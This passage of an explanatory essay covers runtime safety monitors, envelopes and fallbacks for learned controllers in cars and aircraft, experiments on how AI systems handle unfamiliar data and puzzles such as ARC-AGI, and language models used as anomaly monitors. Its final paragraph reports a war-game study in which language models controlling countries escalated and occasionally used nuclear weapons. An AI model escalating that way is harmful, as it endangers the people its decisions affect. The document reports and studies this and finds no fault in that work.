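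Under ASTM F3269, a safety monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to a recovery function when some quantity crosses a trigger threshold. The threshold has to lie inside the true limit. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres, can climb at 5 metres per second, and takes up to 2 seconds to respond. The monitor has to act at 110 metres. If the response takes 3 seconds, the drone may reach 125 metres. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

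They must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (states where some monitor works) ∩ (states where some recovery function works)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must be in both sets. If the drone's monitor needs satellite navigation, which is unreliable between tall buildings, and its parachute needs 30 metres of height to open, the coverage is every state above 30 metres and away from tall buildings. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers should close any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid the aircraft from operating there. They also say the checking parts need the same level of assurance that the untrusted part would have needed by itself.

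Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that any surprises remaining in the learned component of such designs have no effect on the safety of the system. Within the coverage, this is true of surprising outputs, because the monitor will catch anything dangerous the network proposes. The claim does not extend to surprises in the surroundings, since designers calculate coverage from the states in which they expect the aircraft to operate. The ASTM standard excludes operation outside the coverage from its scope.

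### Shields and barrier functions

In reinforcement learning, safety is already a problem during training, because the program learns by trying actions, some of which may be disastrous. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use the term "shield" for a runtime-assurance mechanism used during training. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to compute a shield from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment.

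The computation works backwards from failure, first marking every state that breaks the requirement. It then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The shield removes any action that might lead to a marked state. Every permitted action must leave at least one permitted action for the next step, whatever the environment does within the model.

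Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. The valve lets in at most 2 litres a second and, once open, cannot close for 3 seconds. The shield therefore blocks the program from opening it when the tank contains more than 94 litres. The program can still learn everything else, such as when water is cheap. But if someone fits a pipe that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and 9 litres will flow in before it can close, overfilling the tank by 3 litres.

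A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous quantities such as acceleration. It assigns each state a number h, which is positive inside the envelope, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance. A filter permits an acceleration only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far inside the envelope h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all.

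At 20 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 20 metres every second, and each unit of acceleration makes the stopping distance grow by 0.5 + 20/6 = 3.83 metres a second. With γ = 1, the acceleration can therefore be at most (h − 20) ÷ 3.83. When the car is 63 metres away, h is 20, so it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 53 metres it must brake at no less than 2.6 metres per second squared, and at 43 metres at no less than 5.2, which is within the 6 the brakes can deliver.

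The filter picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the network proposed. This slows the car gradually, whereas the Simplex module does nothing until about 46 metres and then brakes hard. The method works only if the brakes can always satisfy the inequality. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds when the filter receives the full state of the system and the model is correct.

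### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most obstacles on a road are moving, and their drivers make decisions of their own. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for driverless cars. The rule for following another vehicle requires a gap of at least

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B)

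Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, t is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the minimum rate at which it then brakes. The front car's speed is v₂, and its maximum braking rate is B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8. The car behind needs 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47 metres to stop and the one in front needs 25, so the gap must be at least 22 metres. If the gap becomes smaller, the car behind has to brake at b or harder until it is large enough again.

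If everybody obeys the rules and the figures are right, nobody crashes. If other drivers break the rules, a car that complies may still be in a crash, though it would not be at fault, so the guarantee is weaker than safety. The figures can also be wrong when nobody has behaved badly. If the car in front runs into an overturned lorry, for example, it may stop almost on the spot, far more sharply than B allows, and the car behind then needs 47 metres to stop but has only 22.

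### The car on ice

The stationary obstacle shows the same weakness more simply. Suppose ice cuts the car's braking from 6 metres per second squared to 2. It now needs

10 + 20² ÷ (2 × 2) = 110 metres

to stop. When the car is 60 metres from the obstacle, the rule compares 60 with 43 and the monitor's output is "safe", although a crash is already unavoidable if the car can only brake. The Simplex module lets the network hold its speed until the gap is about 45 metres. Then it brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at 16 metres per second.

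No component has malfunctioned. The proof is still correct, because any car that brakes at 6 will stop in 43 metres. In Smith's terms, it shows relative consistency between the rule and a model of the car, and this car no longer fits the model. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantees are invalid when a real system departs significantly from its model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, says that control engineers have traditionally guaranteed safe sets "under nominal conditions".

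### What every such proof assumes

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson holds that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies these conditions to AI and quotes Leveson's observation that accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the process. For a safety envelope, the conditions amount to five assumptions.

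The proofs assume that the designers chose the right variable to measure, and this assumption fails when an event is of a new kind. The braking rule, for example, needs the distance to an obstacle, but a collapsed bridge leaves a hole, which may return no radar echo and so give the same reading as an empty road.

The sensor must also give true readings. ASTM requires checks on the data, such as whether a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and whether it is consistent with the aircraft's other measurements. A compass stuck at 90 passes the range check but fails the consistency check as soon as the aircraft turns. A sensor can also fail when conditions go beyond the tested range, such as when more wet snow covers a radar than in any test. A new combination of failures can also produce a false reading. If a car takes a majority vote among three sensors and two of them fail in the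 same way, they outvote the correct one.

Ice breaks the assumption that the dynamics stay within stated bounds. The rule already includes braking strength, but ice pushes it into a new range. Hobbs and colleagues describe models that allow for uncertainty by using a range of values. If the engineers assume that braking may be anywhere from 4 to 8, the car keeps 60 metres away and is safe on a wet road, but not on ice. New combinations of conditions can also break the assumption. Worn tyres, heavy rain and a full load might each leave enough braking on their own, but too little together.

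The fallback must be safe from whatever state the system is in. If jellyfish block a reactor's only water intake, the shutdown rule fails too, because the fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. Driverless taxis have caused harm by stopping where they were. These cases are mostly new combinations of a familiar fallback and a situation that makes it harmful, though a new kind of event can also make a fallback harmful. The fallback must also be able to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on the same computer and it freezes, neither can apply the brakes.

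Finally, the switch must come in time. The proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state, but a sudden event can put it outside one. If a child runs out from behind a van 30 metres ahead and the car needs 43 metres to stop, it has no safe action left. Braking is still worthwhile because it cuts the speed at impact from 20 metres per second to less than 13, but the guarantee no longer holds. This is a new range for the rule, because the gap has shrunk much faster than the model allows. A new combination can also delay the switch, for instance when so many objects appear at once that the computer falls behind, and each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

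### Rules, learned components and combinations of the two

A purely rule-based design works best where a sensor directly measures the danger, as a thermometer does in a reactor. Engineers can often prove properties of the rules. But a rule set for general driving soon becomes too large to verify, and recognising pedestrians needs a learned component anyway.

A purely learned design may do better in cases the rules omit. A network that has seen many winter roads might slow down on ice even though nobody wrote a rule about friction. But it might equally fail to slow down, and there would be no envelope to limit the damage. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) proposes checking such a network by comparing its outputs between neighbouring training examples with a straight line joining those examples. If the network has learned stopping distances of 13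 metres at 10 metres per second and 43 metres at 20, the line gives 28 metres at 15. An output of 26 metres is plausible, but an output of 60 would be a reason for the developers to collect more data around that speed. The check does not cover inputs outside the range of the training examples.

A hybrid keeps some of the advantages of both. The envelope permits but does not require a speed of 20 metres per second at 60 metres from an obstacle, so a network that detects ice can still drive more carefully than the rule requires. On a dry road, the rule can stop the car if the network proposes something absurd.

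The rule depends on an accurate measurement of the distance to an obstacle. If a learned component detects the obstacles and fails to recognise an overturned boat, the rule will allow the car to drive into it. The proof about the controller still holds, but it assumes correct detection, so the difficulty with out-of-distribution data remains in the perception system. A laser scanner that measures the distance to anything solid reduces this problem because it doesn't need to classify what it detects, but it may also make the car brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag.

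The rule can also block the right action. If a lorry with failed brakes is approaching fast from behind, the safest choice may be to pass the obstacle ahead more closely than the envelope permits. A fixed rule that overrides the network will prevent this even if the network has judged the situation correctly.

### The price of caution

Engineers could account for ice by always assuming the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car would then keep 110 metres from a stationary obstacle when 43 would be enough. In traffic, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule would require a gap of about 95 metres instead of 22. At that speed, with cars 5 metres long, one lane could carry about 700 cars an hour instead of 2,700. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gaps, and the car would have to brake each time to restore its distance.

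Most of these designs involve the same trade-off between safety and performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) says that the fallback guarantees safety "potentially at the cost of performance". In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe that replacing an AI system with a traditional one at a safety threshold works in many fields but limits what the AI can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews switching rules and finds that some of those that need the least computation become more conservative when their underlying proofs cover only a small region.

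If the distance sensor may be wrong by 5 metres, the car has to keep another 5 metres away, so a more accurate sensor allows a shorter gap. Engineers could also use a learned component to estimate the friction of the road. If the estimate can shorten the required gap, the proof depends on the learned component. It is safer to let the estimate only lengthen the gap, because the car then keeps at least the gap set by the fixed rule even if the component fails to detect ice.

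False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, a car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars will do so 36 times an hour. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and prevent rapid switching between controllers.

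### Noticing that the system has left its domain

Since the proofs hold only under stated conditions, designers often add a runtime monitor for the operational design domain (ODD). It checks measurements such as position, temperature and visibility against the ODD's limits and triggers a fallback when one is crossed. A self-driving car might slow down, pull over or ask a driver to take control. An ODD that excluded temperatures below 3 degrees Celsius would keep the car off most icy roads.

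A temperature limit wouldn't keep a vehicle off every slippery road, because temperature is only a substitute for friction. A shaded bridge may stay icy when the air is at 5 degrees, and spilt oil is slippery in summer. Some limits have no sensor at all. Others, such as "no roadworks", require a component that can recognise roadworks, which developers usually have to train. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned detector "would itself require another ODD" (operational design domain). *Science of Safe AI* notes a related problem with monitors, that they have no access to the correct answer while the system is running.

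Combinations of conditions are even harder to define. Christensen and colleagues say that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but that the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance if they depend on something as complex as weather. An ODD that allows speeds up to 30 metres per second and rain up to 50 millimetres an hour also allows both together, even if nobody has tested that combination.

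Their alternative is to build the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a score of 1, which fades with distance from that condition, and the scores from nearby records combine. Suppose an aircraft has landed safely in winds of 10 and 14 metres per second, and engineers set the fading width to 2. A wind of 12 gets exp(−½) ≈ 0.61 from each record, and the two combine to 1 − (1 − 0.61)² ≈ 0.85. A wind of 20 scores only about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, a wind of 12 is inside the ODD and a wind of 20 is outside. The same calculation works with many variables at once, so it can exclude untested combinations of them, but not a new kind of event, because it uses only the recorded variables.

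Even if a monitor detects perfectly that the car has left the ODD, the fallback then has to operate outside the ODD too. The monitor therefore needs to trigger earlier. If the car needs 60 metres of visibility, the monitor should trigger while there is still 100, but in a sudden fog bank visibility may drop below both almost at once.

### What European aviation guidance asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency says in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, that developers should define the operational design domain (ODD) parameters for the learned component separately from the operating conditions for the whole system. These parameters include the brightness of the camera image and the blur caused by vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. The agency also says developers should write requirements for monitoring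 the ODD and the component's performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and recording data in service.

EASA asks for experts in the aircraft system and the learned component to check that the list of parameters is complete. This review is a sensible safeguard, but Thompson's complaint about specifications still applies to it.

Much of the framework is still a proposal. In November 2025 EASA published draft standards for AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded in September. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA will address reinforcement learning and systems that combine learning with written knowledge later. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends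 the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human is remote or absent.

Many designs use a person as the last fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe test flights in which a safety pilot serves as a "catch-all recovery function" for whatever the monitors miss. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

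### Redesign after near misses

Dietterich, a computer scientist who has long worked on machine learning, assumes that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. In his view, safety therefore depends on the organisation around the machine, which has to keep noticing new hazards and changing the design before they cause harm.

Researchers can find some failures before a system enters service. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich describes a simulation in which researchers altered the movements of other vehicles to make a driving system fail. Collisions rose by 376 percent. After the researchers retrained the system on the new cases, it still collided in 17.7 percent of them. Such a search can find new combinations and ranges only of the factors that the simulator represents.

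Dietterich would have operators count anomalies and near misses once the system is in use. If a car that should stay 2 metres from pedestrians passes one at 1.5, its sensors can log the near miss. But if a pedestrian jumps back from the car and the closest distance is 2.3 metres, the car has met its requirement and records no problem. To detect this near miss, a program has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. Dietterich suggests using Judea Pearl's theory of causality for this, and presents it as an open research problem.

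The next step is to diagnose which parts contributed to the near miss. Dietterich thinks an AI system might safely make some repairs itself, such as adding a new danger zone to its route planner or preparing new training data. Others would require a different sensor or a new design. The engineers should therefore keep the whole design process "on standby", with its tools and records ready, so that they can revisit an earlier decision and choose differently. This matters especially for systems that designers have trimmed to save cost or weight, because these may handle known hazards well but have little margin for others.

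The repairs at Thule followed this pattern, with a new filter added after each new source of false echoes. The method depends on getting warnings before the disaster. Suppose an unforeseen hazard causes a crash in one encounter out of 100. A fleet of cars then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of getting through 50 encounters without a crash, so the engineers will probably have dozens of near misses to learn from if they can recognise them. If the hazard causes a crash every time, there will be no near misses, and the outcome of the first encounter will depend entirely on the envelope and fallback the designers have already chosen.

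## Experiments on AI systems given unfamiliar problems

Experiments can partly show how a machine behaves when it meets a problem for the first time. Researchers can hold back one hospital's slides or one set of puzzles while they build a system, then test it on them. This measures the system's error directly, at least for the change the researchers chose to try, whereas learning theory could only put an upper limit on the pedestrian detector's error at night.

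### New hospitals and new cameras

In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that happen in practice. In one of them, the task is to decide whether a microscope image of a lymph node shows a tumour. The researchers trained a network on slides from three hospitals. It correctly classified 93 percent of new images from those hospitals, but only 70 percent of images from a hospital not in the training data. The task was the same, but hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

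Another dataset comes from automatic cameras that photograph wild animals. On images from cameras not used in training, the network's accuracy fell only from 76 to 72 percent. Koh and colleagues also used a score that gives every species equal weight, however rare, and this fell from 47 to 31. Because the network still recognised the common animals, its overall accuracy showed little of this decline. Similarly, with satellite images, the network correctly identified the use of a building or piece of land in 53 percent of images from later years, but in only 32 percent of those from Africa, its worst region.

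Koh and colleagues also tried several methods designed for such changes, including one that looks for relations that stay the same across environments. These methods rarely did better than ordinary training. The datasets cover new combinations, such as a familiar animal against an unfamiliar background, and values somewhat outside the training range. They hardly test new kinds of event, because the correct answer is nearly always one of the labels the network learned.

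### What broader training changed

Also in 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with an older network trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both were 76 percent accurate on ImageNet. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP was 60 percent accurate and the older network 25 percent. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, CLIP was 72 percent accurate and the older network 33 percent.

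Models of this sort also raised the scores on WILDS. Sachin Goyal and colleagues adapted CLIP to the animal photographs, and their model scored about 46 on new cameras, compared with 31 for the original network. On familiar cameras it scored about 60. The adapted model therefore did almost as well on new cameras as the original network had on familiar ones, but the gap between familiar and new cameras narrowed only from 16 points to 14.

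Adapting a pretrained network can also undo some of the benefit. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this across ten datasets. Adjusting all of the network's parameters was 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data than adjusting only the last layer, but 7 points less accurate on changed data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the method that did worse on changed data.

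CLIP may succeed with sketches because it learned to recognise objects in any style, or because it saw many sketches on the internet. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on web images from which they had removed drawings and other renditions. These models did much worse on renditions, so much of CLIP's original success came from examples in the training data. The explanation hardly matters for getting a car to recognise pedestrians at night, but it does matter for events that nobody has photographed, since broad training cannot have included them.

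### Detectors on near and far inputs

In experiments on detection, results differ greatly between inputs very unlike the training data and inputs only slightly unlike it. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Jingyang Zhang and colleagues tested many detectors using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They measured how often a detector gives a higher unfamiliarity score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring would do this half the time.

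One of the better methods ordered about 96 percent of the pairs correctly for "far" images, such as close-ups of textures, but only 78 percent for "near" images, whose subjects resemble the 1,000 categories without belonging to them. The simplest method, which uses the network's own confidence, ordered 85 percent of the far pairs and 76 percent of the near pairs correctly. Most of the progress had therefore been on the easier problem. This fits the proofs that detection is learnable when unfamiliar data keep a minimum distance from ordinary data.

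Some of the apparent mistakes were faults in the tests, which marked detectors wrong for correctly accepting an image. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the images that researchers had been using as unfamiliar examples and found that, in some collections, more than half contained an object from one of the ordinary categories.

Pretraining also helps detectors recognize unfamiliar images. Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested this on two image collections that are hard to tell apart, one familiar to the detector and one not. Given an image from each, the best earlier detectors picked the unfamiliar one about 85 percent of the time. A large pretrained network raised this to 96 percent, and adding ten example images from each unfamiliar category raised it above 99 percent. Developers can only add such examples for hazards they have already foreseen.

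In a vehicle, false alarms matter as well. If engineers set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images pass, a camera that takes ten images a second would set off about 30 false alarms a minute. Consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would come in bursts. A system could wait for several in a row before reacting, but the vehicle would then have less distance in which to stop.

### Three monitors for an aircraft landing

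Testing a detector on image collections does not show how useful it would be to a control system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, came closer to measuring this by attaching monitors to a small neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made a mistake on 20.2 percent of the test images, judged by a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway.

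The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach path in the operational design domain (ODD). The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixels and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third examines the numbers in the network's last layer and rejects a detection if those numbers fall outside the region that correct detections usually occupy.

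| Monitor | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (ODD) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All the percentages are shares of the 2,212 images. Together the monitors catch almost half of the mistakes, but they reject 40.8 percent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 40.8 percent of the mistakes. Of the images that all three monitors accept, 17.7 percent (10.5 ÷ 59.2) still contain a mistake, compared with 20.2 percent without monitors. The first two monitors do hardly better than chance on this set of images. The third is more selective, rejecting about a tenth of the images and catching a fifth of the mistakes.

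The second monitor works much better on pictures that Dario and colleagues deliberately spoiled. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of the images and the monitor rejected every one. With the lightest noise, the monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the network got 68 percent of them right. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of the images, but the monitor caught only 6 of every 39 errors, presumably because this blur leaves the four properties close to their usual values. The monitor therefore handled some kinds of distortion and not others, depending on whether its designers had picked a property that the distortion changed.

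The third monitor failed when it was most needed, catching fewer than 5 of the 82 percentage points of error under the heaviest noise. It relies on signals from the same network that the noise disrupts, so its failures are not independent of the network's.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use. They kept their monitors simple to illustrate the principle, so better ones surely exist. They also assessed each image separately, while an aircraft on approach collects many images of the same runway and could compare them. Even so, the experiment shows why any claim that a system can detect situations it can't handle needs a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate, since unfamiliar images and images the network gets wrong are often different.

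### Letters in the wrong order

Felin and Sako claim that AI cannot reason far beyond its data, and they support this with puzzles as well as business cases. In one puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to make the same change to "i j k l". The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. Language models solved this easily.

Then the experimenters swap some letters of the alphabet, so that it begins a, u, c, d and later runs q, r, s, t, b, v. The same change to "q r s t" now gives "q r s b". This is a new combination, since the letters and the idea of a next letter are familiar and only the order is new. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that people still did well with such alphabets, while the GPT models of the time did much worse than with the normal one. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the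 models' difficulty was in counting along an unfamiliar list. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

Felin and Sako also mention a puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, because Alice is one of them, but many models answered one. Such failures showed that a model could look competent on familiar puzzles and fail on slight variations, which is a good reason to test a safety system on variations. They are weaker evidence about what computers can ever do, as results on Felin and Sako's third example have shown.

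### Puzzles without instructions

That third example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The designers keep some puzzles secret so that developers cannot train on them. When Felin and Sako wrote, people still did much better than AI systems on these puzzles.

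The ARC Prize Foundation now runs three versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grids than the first version. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third, which consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The games use no language and assume only basic ideas such as objects and movement.

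Progress has been very fast. According to ARC Prize (2025), the winner of that year's competition solved 24 percent of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the best commercial model 37.6 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 0.43 percent on the games and Anthropic's scored 0.18 percent. The table shows the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November 2026.

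| Version | Best model | Individual people |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | about 64% of puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | about 60% of puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 42% of attempts |

GPT-6.2 has the top score on all three versions, tied with several other models on the first. The human score for the first version comes from a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, and the human score for the second comes from the foundation's own trials.

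The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. In the 25 games whose records are public, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players succeeded in one game, but only two of fourteen did in another.

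A model scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than the median person who completed that level. People who got stuck are not counted in the median. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this slightly earlier model used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

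### The same model with a better memory

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between actions. In a second set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the first set-up and 99.9 percent in the second, according to ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the standard set-up in early December was 81.2 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3 percent. The 100 percent in the table comes from the second set-up.

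The effect was more striking in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. In the foundation's study, eight of the eleven people who tried that game finished it.

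We should be careful in interpreting both successes and failures. The near-zero scores in spring did not show a limit of the technology. Scores rose within months, partly because the models improved and partly because the test no longer discarded their memory. But if a change of settings can take a model from one level to six, a change of settings in a vehicle could also make the model perform worse, and a safety engineer would need to test the whole system again.

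### Building a model of an unfamiliar game

How GPT-6 Astra solved the games matters more to the objection than its score. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, which control moved which part, and what to do next. In another set-up, where it could write programs, it built tools for the game it was playing. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a way through, then added rules for combat, and then a program for patrolling guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

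A moving patrol was a new kind of event for the first of these programs, whose variables described only a maze. The model detected that this description was inadequate and extended it. Critics such as Jaeger hold that an algorithm cannot leave the frame it starts with. A defender of that view could reply that the language model already had the concept of a patrol, so the event was only a new combination of existing concepts for the system as a whole. That is fair, but it weakens the objection considerably, because a system that can assemble new variables from a very large stock of concepts will meet far fewer events it cannot describe than one with fixed variables.

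AI systems can solve unfamiliar problems without a giant data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that runs without internet access on an openly available model. In each game, it tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files. Its developers did not train it on the test games. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics card and 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with four. Faisal reports that the competition's winners reached 72.56 percent on the secret games and 91.25 percent on the secret grids.

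Frieder's system had nine hours for the games and twelve for the grids. The games do not advance until the player moves, however long that takes, whereas a car keeps moving while its computer works out what to do. The games are also deterministic, so an action that worked once will work again in the same position. Their scoring is also lenient about mistakes. The foundation found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the best possible result unreachable, and it changed the scoring so that such bad luck would count for less. This makes sense in a test of reasoning, but Thompson's cases are entirely about unlucky early choices.

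The player can also see on the screen when it has reached the goal. An operator facing an unforeseen fault in a plant may get no such signal and may have no chance to experiment. In that case, a system that wrongly reports a solution is more dangerous than one that reports failure, because the operator has no reason to switch to a fallback.

### Language models as monitors

A language model can be useful in a vehicle without controlling it. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi and colleagues tried using one to spot scenes in which familiar objects appear in unusual combinations. One example was a lorry carrying a set of traffic lights. A car's vision system may correctly recognise the lights, causing the car to stop for them on an open road. No sensor has failed, and a monitor that checks brightness would detect nothing unusual. But a model trained on human writing has enough general knowledge to infer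 that lights on the back of a lorry do not direct traffic.

Such reasoning takes time. If the model needs three seconds to answer, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres before the answer arrives, more than the 43 metres it needs to stop. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Rohan Sinha and colleagues split the work between a fast stage and a slow one to deal with this delay.

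1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and a program compares it with lists stored from ordinary operation. If the nearest ones are too far away, it raises an alarm.
2. A large language model then considers whether the oddity matters and, if so, picks a fallback from a menu that the engineers have written.
3. While the large model is working, the controller keeps to a path from which every fallback on the menu is still possible.

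Suppose a delivery drone can land in a field or on a roof, and the large model needs up to three seconds to assess a scene. When the quick comparison flags an anomaly, the controller must keep both sites within reach for those three seconds. If the model then detects a fire on the roof, the drone lands in the field. Sinha and colleagues found that the quick comparison spotted anomalies better than using a GPT model to reason about every scene, even though it used much smaller models. They demonstrated the approach on drones and on simulated cars.

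This is a hybrid architecture, so it still needs a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. The scene description must also include whatever is unusual. If the camera software labels the fire as "orange roof", the language model cannot correct the error.

In 2025, Milan Ganai and colleagues proposed a way to save more time. During normal operation, a large model works out what could go wrong and where the vehicle could safely go. When a monitor raises an alarm, most of the slow reasoning is already finished and the system only has to plan a route. In tests on a drone and other robots, this was more reliable than calling on a slow model after the alarm. The approach again relies on anticipating problems, but this is now done by a model that can take into account the particular street the vehicle is on, and not only by engineers years earlier.

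### Rare events on the road

To find unusual events for testing cars, Kaican Li and colleagues (2022) searched existing driving records for objects that ordinary training sets omit or rarely contain, and collected 1,500 scenes in a dataset called CODA. Standard detectors, which find most cars and pedestrians, found very few of these objects. None scored above 12.8 percent on a measure that averages the share of objects found over stricter and looser standards of accuracy. Those detectors are now several years old, and they could choose only from a fixed list of categories, which did not cover many of these objects.

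In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations that each make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. Human raters compared possible responses to each situation, because a system that responds differently from the recorded driver may still have driven well.

Simulators can produce rare events in much larger numbers. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously when this was most likely to cause a crash, then corrected the estimated crash rate for the added danger. Suppose the simulator makes a reckless lane change 1,000 times as frequent as it is on real roads, and the car being tested has 50 crashes because of it in 10 million simulated kilometres. Each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 0.05 crashes per 10 million kilometres, or one crash per 200 million kilometres.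 Feng and colleagues reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The correction works only for events that the simulator can already produce, since multiplying a probability of zero by 1,000 still gives zero. Simulators that generate video are less restricted because an engineer can describe the scene in words. In February 2026, Waymo presented one that could show a tornado or an elephant on the road. It is still unclear whether these scenes are accurate. A generated elephant may look right but move in a way no real elephant does, and a car trained to avoid it would learn to respond to movements it will never encounter on the road.

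### Simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can test launch on warning, Thompson's most alarming case, in reality, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries instead. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a game with eight countries, using the same model to control all eight in each run. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

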